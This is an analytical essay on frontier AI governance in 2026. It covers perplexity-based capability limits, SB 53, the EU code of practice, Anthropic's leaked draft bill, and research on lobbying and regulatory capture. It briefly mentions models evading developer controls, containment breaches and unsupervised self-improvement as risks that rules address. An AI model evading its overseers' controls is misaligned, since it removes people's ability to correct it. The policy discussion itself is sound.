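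The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 2.08 for the first model and 1.39 for the second. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures. Pachocki wrote that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

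Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He also argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning.

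Suppose the companies agree not to go below a perplexity of 4 until they can reliably monitor such a model. One of them stops its initial training at 4.1 and spends the money saved on reinforcement learning. Its model may become much better at writing software or running experiments yet still comply with the limit, because perplexity was measured before the reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objection is serious, but it does not make the measure useless. A limit could combine loss with tests of the finished model, and Pachocki had suggested using other measurements too.

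A bigger gap is that no one is in place to enforce the limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but proposed no procedure for deciding. OpenAI had earlier favoured an international body able to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could check compliance. Without government approval, rivals who agree to hold back their products might also break competition law.

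### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first prominent safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The Seoul commitments then spread the idea to other companies. The EU included it in its code of practice in July 2025, and the code's drafters deliberately built on existing frameworks. California included it in SB 53 in September 2025.

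Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a signatory writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and gives the AI Office a report on each model, normally before putting it on the market. The AI Office can then question whether these measures meet the company's legal duties.

SB 53 leaves more to the company. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, but California does not decide whether the thresholds are sensible. The developer must follow the framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

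When legislators copy company practice into law, they know the measures are feasible because somebody already uses them. The rules also reach companies that would never have volunteered, and developers can no longer quietly abandon a promise. Company practice can also fill gaps in legislation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the code demands extensive measures against it.

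The same article warns that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. Anything the companies have left out is also unlikely to be added later. Civil society groups, for example, tried and failed to get discrimination onto the code's mandatory list.

A less obvious drawback of enforcement is that it can lead companies to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework promises eight weeks of testing and another's promises "appropriate" testing. If the first tests for six weeks, it has broken its promise and California can fine it. If the second tests for two weeks, the state has to argue about what "appropriate" means. The second developer tested less but is safer in court, so a lawyer would advise the first to adopt the vaguer wording at the next revision.

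The fine may also be too small to deter the developer. In the earlier example, an extra month of testing cost the developer $10 million in lost sales. A single fine of $1 million would leave it $9 million better off for breaking its promise, before counting the damage to its reputation.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The next dispute is over a federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

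On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft's terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

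The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

Politico noted that the wording of Anthropic's draft mirrors SB 53, but the two use the numbers differently. California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to set how severe a danger must be before the government can intervene. A threshold for when a company should start taking precautions is much too high for deciding when the state may act, because by the time a danger of that size is "imminent" there may be little left to prevent.

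*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluation, but the FRONTIER Act includes standards and licences for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

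His reasoning holds even though the draft bans payment by result. Suppose a careful evaluator charges $5 million and takes eight weeks, a quick one charges $1 million and takes two, and each week of delay costs the developer $2 million. The careful evaluation costs the developer $21 million in all and the quick one $5 million. Everyone in the business will notice that developers hire the quick evaluator, even though neither fee depends on the finding.

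To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own case in federal court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge could still weigh that harm, and it might justify a block. If a block would cost $500 million and the model had a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion, twice the cost of the block.

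The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, as the FRONTIER Act would. Unlike that act, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

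Anthropic at first defended the draft's substance. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented "sensible policies" the company had been advocating since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that policymakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that only a few offices had received the text. He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some ideas, such as slowing the pace of development, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company that circulates a weak draft makes it the starting point for negotiation.

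Cimino called the company's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the change as a response to safety advocates. On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

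Anthropic may have put its business first. Or it may have feared an administration that had already made it block foreign users from its strongest models, and wanted a judge between itself and the White House. That fear is reasonable, but the draft deals with it by making every intervention hard, including justified ones. The leak also let outsiders criticise the text while the company could still change it, which no official process had done.

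| Arrangement | Who sets the danger thresholds | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework alone | The developer | The developer and any assessors it invites | The developer |
| SB 53 | The developer | The developer, with the attorney general enforcing what it published | The developer; the law adds no power to block |
| EU code of practice | The developer, for risks that the code partly specifies | The AI Office | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
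| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, for blocking a model | Private evaluators who certify themselves | The developer, or a federal court if the Commerce Department asks |

### A ban instead of a framework

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar rejected this whole approach in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

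Under Anthropic's draft, a developer may go ahead unless the government proves that a particular model is about to cause a disaster. Under the ban, Congress would forbid a whole class of systems, regardless of how a company judged its own safeguards. This would also put rivals in the same country on an equal footing, but its effect would depend heavily on the definition. Too broad a list of precursor traits would ban useful software that people already have, which is *Reason*'s complaint, while too narrow a list would let developers design around it. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless their own governments joined in.

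The two camps are closer on one point. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Kaplan wrote in December that developers must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight. They may disagree about how much oversight would make it acceptable, but the main difference is that Kaplan was discussing limits that companies would adopt, while Casar wants one that companies could not repeal.

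### Mixed designs

Several arrangements fall between voluntary company commitments and bans, with companies or private experts doing the safety work and a public authority backing it.

Licensed evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act, are the most developed option. The government sets standards, private firms do the assessments, and a firm that is too lenient can lose its licence. The 2025 proposal for private governance described earlier is similar, though developers could choose whether to join. The weakness is that the licensing agency has to notice leniency, so it would need its own skilled evaluators, whom governments find hard to recruit.

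When the law holds companies to their own published safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, the government needs less expertise, because an official only has to compare what a company did with what it published. This also tempts companies to promise little. A legislature could set minimum requirements for every framework and let an agency raise them as the technology changes, but companies would then lobby the agency over each revision.

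A state can also bind a single company. When OpenAI restructured its business, state attorneys general secured commitments about its safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover the choices that led to the Hugging Face attack, including how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume training. It wants OpenAI's non-profit parent to answer for those choices. Such commitments can be stricter than a general law, but they apply only to that developer, and only the officials who secured them can enforce them.

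Embedded assessors could become part of a public system if a law gave them a right of access that the company could not withdraw. They would still depend on employees to tell them what to look for. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so a law that relied on them would have to add them.

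## What decides whether participants change the outcome

Taking part in meetings on a draft law is different from influencing it. A company can attend every meeting without changing the text, or attend none and still get what it wants because officials expect it to object and write the draft accordingly. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) uses a standard definition of influence as a causal relation between what someone wants from a decision and what is decided. To establish that a participant had influence, a researcher has to show that the outcome would have been different without it.

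### How researchers measure influence

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing submissions with the draft and final texts | Who got what they asked for | Whether they got it because they asked |
| Counting meetings and lobbyists | Who had access | What officials did as a result |
| Interviewing participants and observers | Who people think had influence, even through private channels | Whether they are right |
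| Tracing a decision step by step through documents and interviews | How a request reached the text | Influence that left no trace |

The first method is the easiest to misread because it can count changes that officials had already decided to make. Suppose a trade association asks for ten changes to a draft and gets eight, while a patients' group asks for ten and gets two. If officials had already decided to make seven of the association's eight changes and neither of the patients' two, the association changed one clause and the patients' group changed two, even though the association looks four times as influential. Those two clauses may also have been the ones the patients cared about most.

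Comparing texts can also miss influence. A group that stops a weak rule from becoming even weaker has made a difference, even if it gets nothing it asked for. Overall, Dür expects text comparison to overestimate influence and step-by-step tracing to underestimate it. Tracing can miss a private dinner because it leaves no document, and researchers may mistake missing evidence for missing influence. He recommends combining methods.

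Meeting counts are weaker evidence that participants changed the outcome, because they show who met with officials but not whether the officials acted on what they heard. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interviewed expert said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

Participants' own accounts of their influence are unreliable. A lobbyist may exaggerate her success to impress clients or play it down to avoid alarming opponents. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power.

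### The collective action problem

Suppose a planned rule would cost a firm €50 million, and exempting the firm would cost a million other people €100 each. If the firm spends €1 million on lawyers, studies and meetings, it can raise its chance of an exemption by five percentage points. That increase is worth €2.5 million on average, which leaves the firm with an average net gain of €1.5 million.

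The million people stand to lose €100 million in total, twice as much as the firm. If they made the same €1 million effort and cut the chance of an exemption by five percentage points, each would gain €5 on average. Nobody would fund that alone, but if everyone gave €1, each would end up €4 better off. However, anyone who kept the euro would get almost the same protection as long as the others paid, because each person's euro adds only five millionths of a euro to their own expected gain. Few people therefore contribute, and officials hear mostly from the firm.

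*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites George Stigler's 1971 argument that firms with concentrated stakes have stronger reasons to influence rules than dispersed consumers do. Economists call this the collective action problem. Frontier developers are in the position of those firms because there are few of them and each would bear a large share of the cost of a strict rule.

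Even when the stakes for the public are high, each person has little financial reason to contribute to a campaign. If each person stood to lose €100,000, a contribution of €1 would still return only half a cent to the giver. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe pay for campaigns against it anyway, out of conviction, and foundations fund others, so the public is underrepresented but not completely absent. In the United States, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

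More lobbying does not always mean more success. scilog's *The single market of interests* describes a project that compared the preferences of more than 1,000 interest groups with the results of 70 European Commission proposals. Business groups got their way less often than groups defending broad interests such as the environment or consumers. Dür, who led the project, thinks the Commission and the European Parliament favour such causes because visible benefits to the public help justify their authority. For example, the two institutions abolished mobile roaming charges despite strong resistance from telecoms companies.

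This is good evidence against the view that business simply gets the European laws it wants, but like every comparison of texts, it can't rule out that the consumer groups succeeded because officials already agreed with them. A sample of published proposals also leaves out any that lobbyists stopped before publication, a bias Dür himself warned about in 2008.

In *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) argue that business can protect its interests when there is little conflict between interest groups. If they are right, companies should do better in obscure technical settings that few opponents have the time or money to follow, such as the standards committee JTC 21, than in public disputes.

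### Regulatory capture and its routes

Stigler thought regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve those it regulates, was the norm, with regulation generally "acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which AI meets: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and highly concentrated resources.

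Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused that outcome. If a developer persuades a regulator to drop a faulty test, there is no capture, because the public benefits. A bad law that legislators write without any help from industry is a different kind of policy failure.

The definition is demanding because people disagree about the public interest. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 and heard 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. The same light rule may look like good policy to someone who puts innovation first and like capture to someone who puts safety first.

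The experts described several routes to capture. The most common, raised in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. A company can offer its own safety policy as the model for a law, or warn that any regulation would let China win. It can also move the discussion to engineering details, where its staff know more than the other participants, so a union that wants to discuss who should bear a risk has little to say.

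In nine interviews, experts said that companies also managed what officials knew, for instance by withholding details of their training data while publicising helpful uses of AI. The low citation counts that Tran and colleagues found in companies' public comments do not rule this out, because citation counts cannot detect withheld information. Companies can also leave part of the argument to their trade associations, whose comments contained more than three times as many legal citations as those of individual companies for the same length of text.

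Staff moves between government and industry can give a company contacts and inside knowledge. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied for the start-up Mistral over the EU AI Act. An official who hopes for a job in industry may also go easy on potential employers. But a government that banned all such moves would struggle to hire people who understand frontier models.

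Companies' funding influences policy partly through people outside government. Ten interviews covered companies' influence over academics, who often depend on them for money and computing power. A company can support researchers who already agree with it, without having to change anyone's mind. Four experts considered political donations and gifts important. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. These staff may give good advice, but one former staffer thought they made the strictest forms of regulation less likely.

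Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the classic form of capture, in which established companies use strict rules to keep out newcomers. The study is now dated, because it took place before any of the governments concerned enforced rules for general-purpose AI. Its sample was also small and not random, and included nobody working for a developer of such AI.

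*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) expanded the list of known routes to regulatory capture. It sorted 27 mechanisms into five categories and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate and research were the most common category, followed by breaches or strained interpretations of existing laws. The study also covers governments' own part more fully than earlier work, including ministers who repeat an industry's arguments and officials who own shares in companies.

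The 249 instances are a poor guide to how common each mechanism is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Two people labelled each article separately and agreed completely on only 21 of the 100, then settled the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture has gone or what causes it. Many of their instances are attempts at influence, which count as capture under the stricter definition only if they succeed and harm the public.

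### The Digital Omnibus and the lobbying papers

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, is a good test of what comparing texts can prove. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposals with the lobbying papers of technology companies and their associations.

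Three of the matches concern the AI Act. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked for the rules for high-risk systems to be delayed until at least 12 months after the relevant standards were published, and the Commission proposed to postpone them by up to almost a year and a half. DOT Europe, another association, wanted to end the requirement that providers enter systems in a public database when the systems are in sensitive fields but the providers have judged them not to be high-risk. These entries let outsiders see who has exempted themselves. The Commission proposed to delete the requirement. Google asked for wider permission to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and the Commission proposed that too.

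Other causes could explain the similarities. The technical standards were late, which gave the Commission a reason to postpone the rules regardless of who asked. The Commission was also running a broader campaign to cut regulation, and the Trump administration was pressing for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl acknowledge both the campaign and the American pressure. They also attribute the decisive lobbying on automated decisions about people to insurers rather than technology companies, which makes their account more believable than one that blamed technology companies for everything.

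A bigger weakness is that the analysis concentrates on requests that succeeded. Meta had asked the EU to pause the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, yet the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026. DigitalEurope had wanted to abolish all compulsory registration, not just one part of it. Without a full list of requests, including those that failed and those from rights groups, nobody can calculate how often each side won. Internal drafts showing that a clause changed soon after a meeting would be much stronger evidence that the meeting caused the change.

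The Business and Human Rights Centre, which collects companies' replies to such allegations, invited the companies and associations to respond. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not, according to the Centre's *EU*. The rejections it published from Apple, Snap and TikTok concern a separate report on the Digital Fairness Act. Without responses, the public lacks the companies' account of what they asked for and why, though not responding is not an admission.

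### Taking part without power

*To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives. The vast majority consulted people on narrow details of a system without giving them real power over decisions. The article adds that participation often ends when the system is launched, although its developers keep changing it.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) describes what seems to be the same review as covering 80 research articles on academic software projects. That makes it weak evidence about governments, since a ministry sometimes has a duty to answer the public and an academic team does not. The pattern is still a warning, because these researchers chose to involve outsiders and had less money at stake than a frontier developer, yet kept the main decisions for themselves.

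Kallina and colleagues compared guidance on participation with commercial practice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, which recommended participation for benefits such as redistributing power, anticipating risks and letting the public scrutinise AI. But when they surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them, they found that companies involved outsiders mainly to give customers what they wanted or to comply with rules. A bank might, for example, involve stakeholders by asking customers whether its loan app is easy to use, but never hear from the people whose applications the app rejects.

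The same word refers to different activities in the guidance and in practice, so a government that requires companies to "involve stakeholders" may just get more customer research. To get anything else, the government would have to specify who must take part, at what stage, and which decisions they can change.

### Money, seats, minutes and reasons

Paying people to take part is the most direct answer to the collective action problem. In the earlier example, a public grant of €1 million could fund a campaign that cancelled out the firm's. The people would avoid an expected loss of €5 million and the firm would lose an expected gain of €2.5 million, so society would gain €1.5 million after paying for the grant. Because the two campaigns would cancel out, the final text might look as if neither side had any influence.

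The Carnegie Council essay warns that participants funded by a company can hardly be expected to oppose it robustly. A government can also stop funding a group that criticises it, so a multi-year grant from an independent body is safer than an annual one from the ministry writing the rule. Even with secure funding, organisations have to choose which initiatives to join, as the essay counted about 600 on non-binding technology rules alone in 2021.

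Seat quotas guarantee that a group is present, but how much influence they give it depends on the voting rule. If civil society holds five of the 20 seats on a committee that decides by simple majority, the other 15 members can ignore it. If a decision needs 16 votes, those 15 need the support of at least one of the five. Quotas would have prevented the worst imbalance on JTC 21, but a quota on the EU's Advisory Forum, where non-profits hold about a fifth of the seats, would not make its advice binding. The organiser also has to keep trade associations out of the seats reserved for civil society.

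Published minutes help researchers trace influence and let absent groups answer an argument before it reaches the final text. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and one described dinners that stretched the limits on gifts. Minutes cover only recorded meetings and help only readers who can interpret them.

A small study in the Netherlands illustrates the second limit. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight people from a city administration, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices examined software that helps caseworkers decide who gets welfare. The city already described the software in a public register. Together, the participants identified hazards that were not apparent from the register alone, such as people being unable to contest a wrong decision.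 Their contribution improved the analysis, but the study gave them no power to change the software.

A duty to give reasons requires officials to address objections, but not to accept them. *When Will They Listen?* found that American agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often. The duty therefore seems more likely to get unclear rules fixed than to change a policy officials have already settled on.

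The quality of an argument may still matter more than the power of the person making it. Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the US securities regulator from 2010 to 2022. The regulator was more responsive to high-quality comments than to those from committee chairs and other powerful members. But he measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited a comment, and agencies often cite comments without changing the rule in response.

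### Giving outsiders the regulator's powers

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger remedy called tripartism. It gives a public interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

*Tripartism* (2018 online edition) starts from a dilemma. When the same officials deal with the same company for years, the two sides learn to trust each other, so the company admits problems early and the regulator gives it time to fix them. But the same closeness can make the regulator too lenient. A government can rotate its staff or limit their discretion, but either step also damages the useful cooperation. Under tripartism, the officials can stay because a third party watches them and can act if they are too lenient.

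The EU's AI Office, for example, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report their containment breaches. Under tripartism, a technically skilled civil society group would read the answers, attend the meetings about them and ask a court to step in if the AI Office accepted a poor explanation. This would give the group much more power than any non-profit has on the Advisory Forum. It would also require security checks, since the answers could help an attacker. A company might also disclose less in a report that a hostile group would read.

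*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. A campaign group has its own interests, so it may reject a sensible settlement because a public fight brings in donations, or go easy on a company whose founder funds it. Governments could reduce this danger by appointing the group for a fixed term and letting others compete to replace it. The objection is also a good reason to grant access and a seat first, because they are easier to withdraw than a right to sue.

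### The price of wider participation

Participation takes time, and the delay can do harm. If a rule would prevent €2 million of harm a week, delaying it for a 12-week consultation allows €24 million of harm. If the consultation makes the rule 5% more effective, the rule prevents another €100,000 of harm a week, or €26 million over five years, so the wait is only just worthwhile. If the rule will be obsolete in two years, the gain is only about €10 million and the wait isn't worthwhile. When a danger is urgent, a government can issue a temporary rule at once and consult while it is in force.

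*To be truly participative* distinguishes decisions that need speed from those that only seem urgent to the people building a system. Companies can also use delay as a tactic. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote a document from a court case in which Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" a European privacy law. Google may have been boasting, but a firm deadline for comments would limit that tactic without excluding anyone.

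Another objection is that groups may not represent the people they speak for. The Carnegie Council essay observes that civil society delegates usually come from large international organisations with offices in capital cities. Within smaller communities, age, gender and ethnicity affect whose voice carries weight. Wei and colleagues also heard that large corporations may have more control than small ones over their trade associations' positions. An organiser can ask every group how it reached its position and whom it consulted. A group with no mandate may still have a good argument, but officials should not treat its view as that of millions of people.

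Taking part can also make a weak result look legitimate. Organisers can cite the consultation as a reason to go ahead, even if the people they consulted objected. Reporters Without Borders avoided this by leaving the talks on the EU's code of practice, but a group that leaves also gives up whatever influence it had. Its departure hurts the organiser only if the organiser needs its endorsement. A better arrangement lets participants publish their dissent alongside the final text, so they can keep arguing for improvements without appearing to endorse the result.
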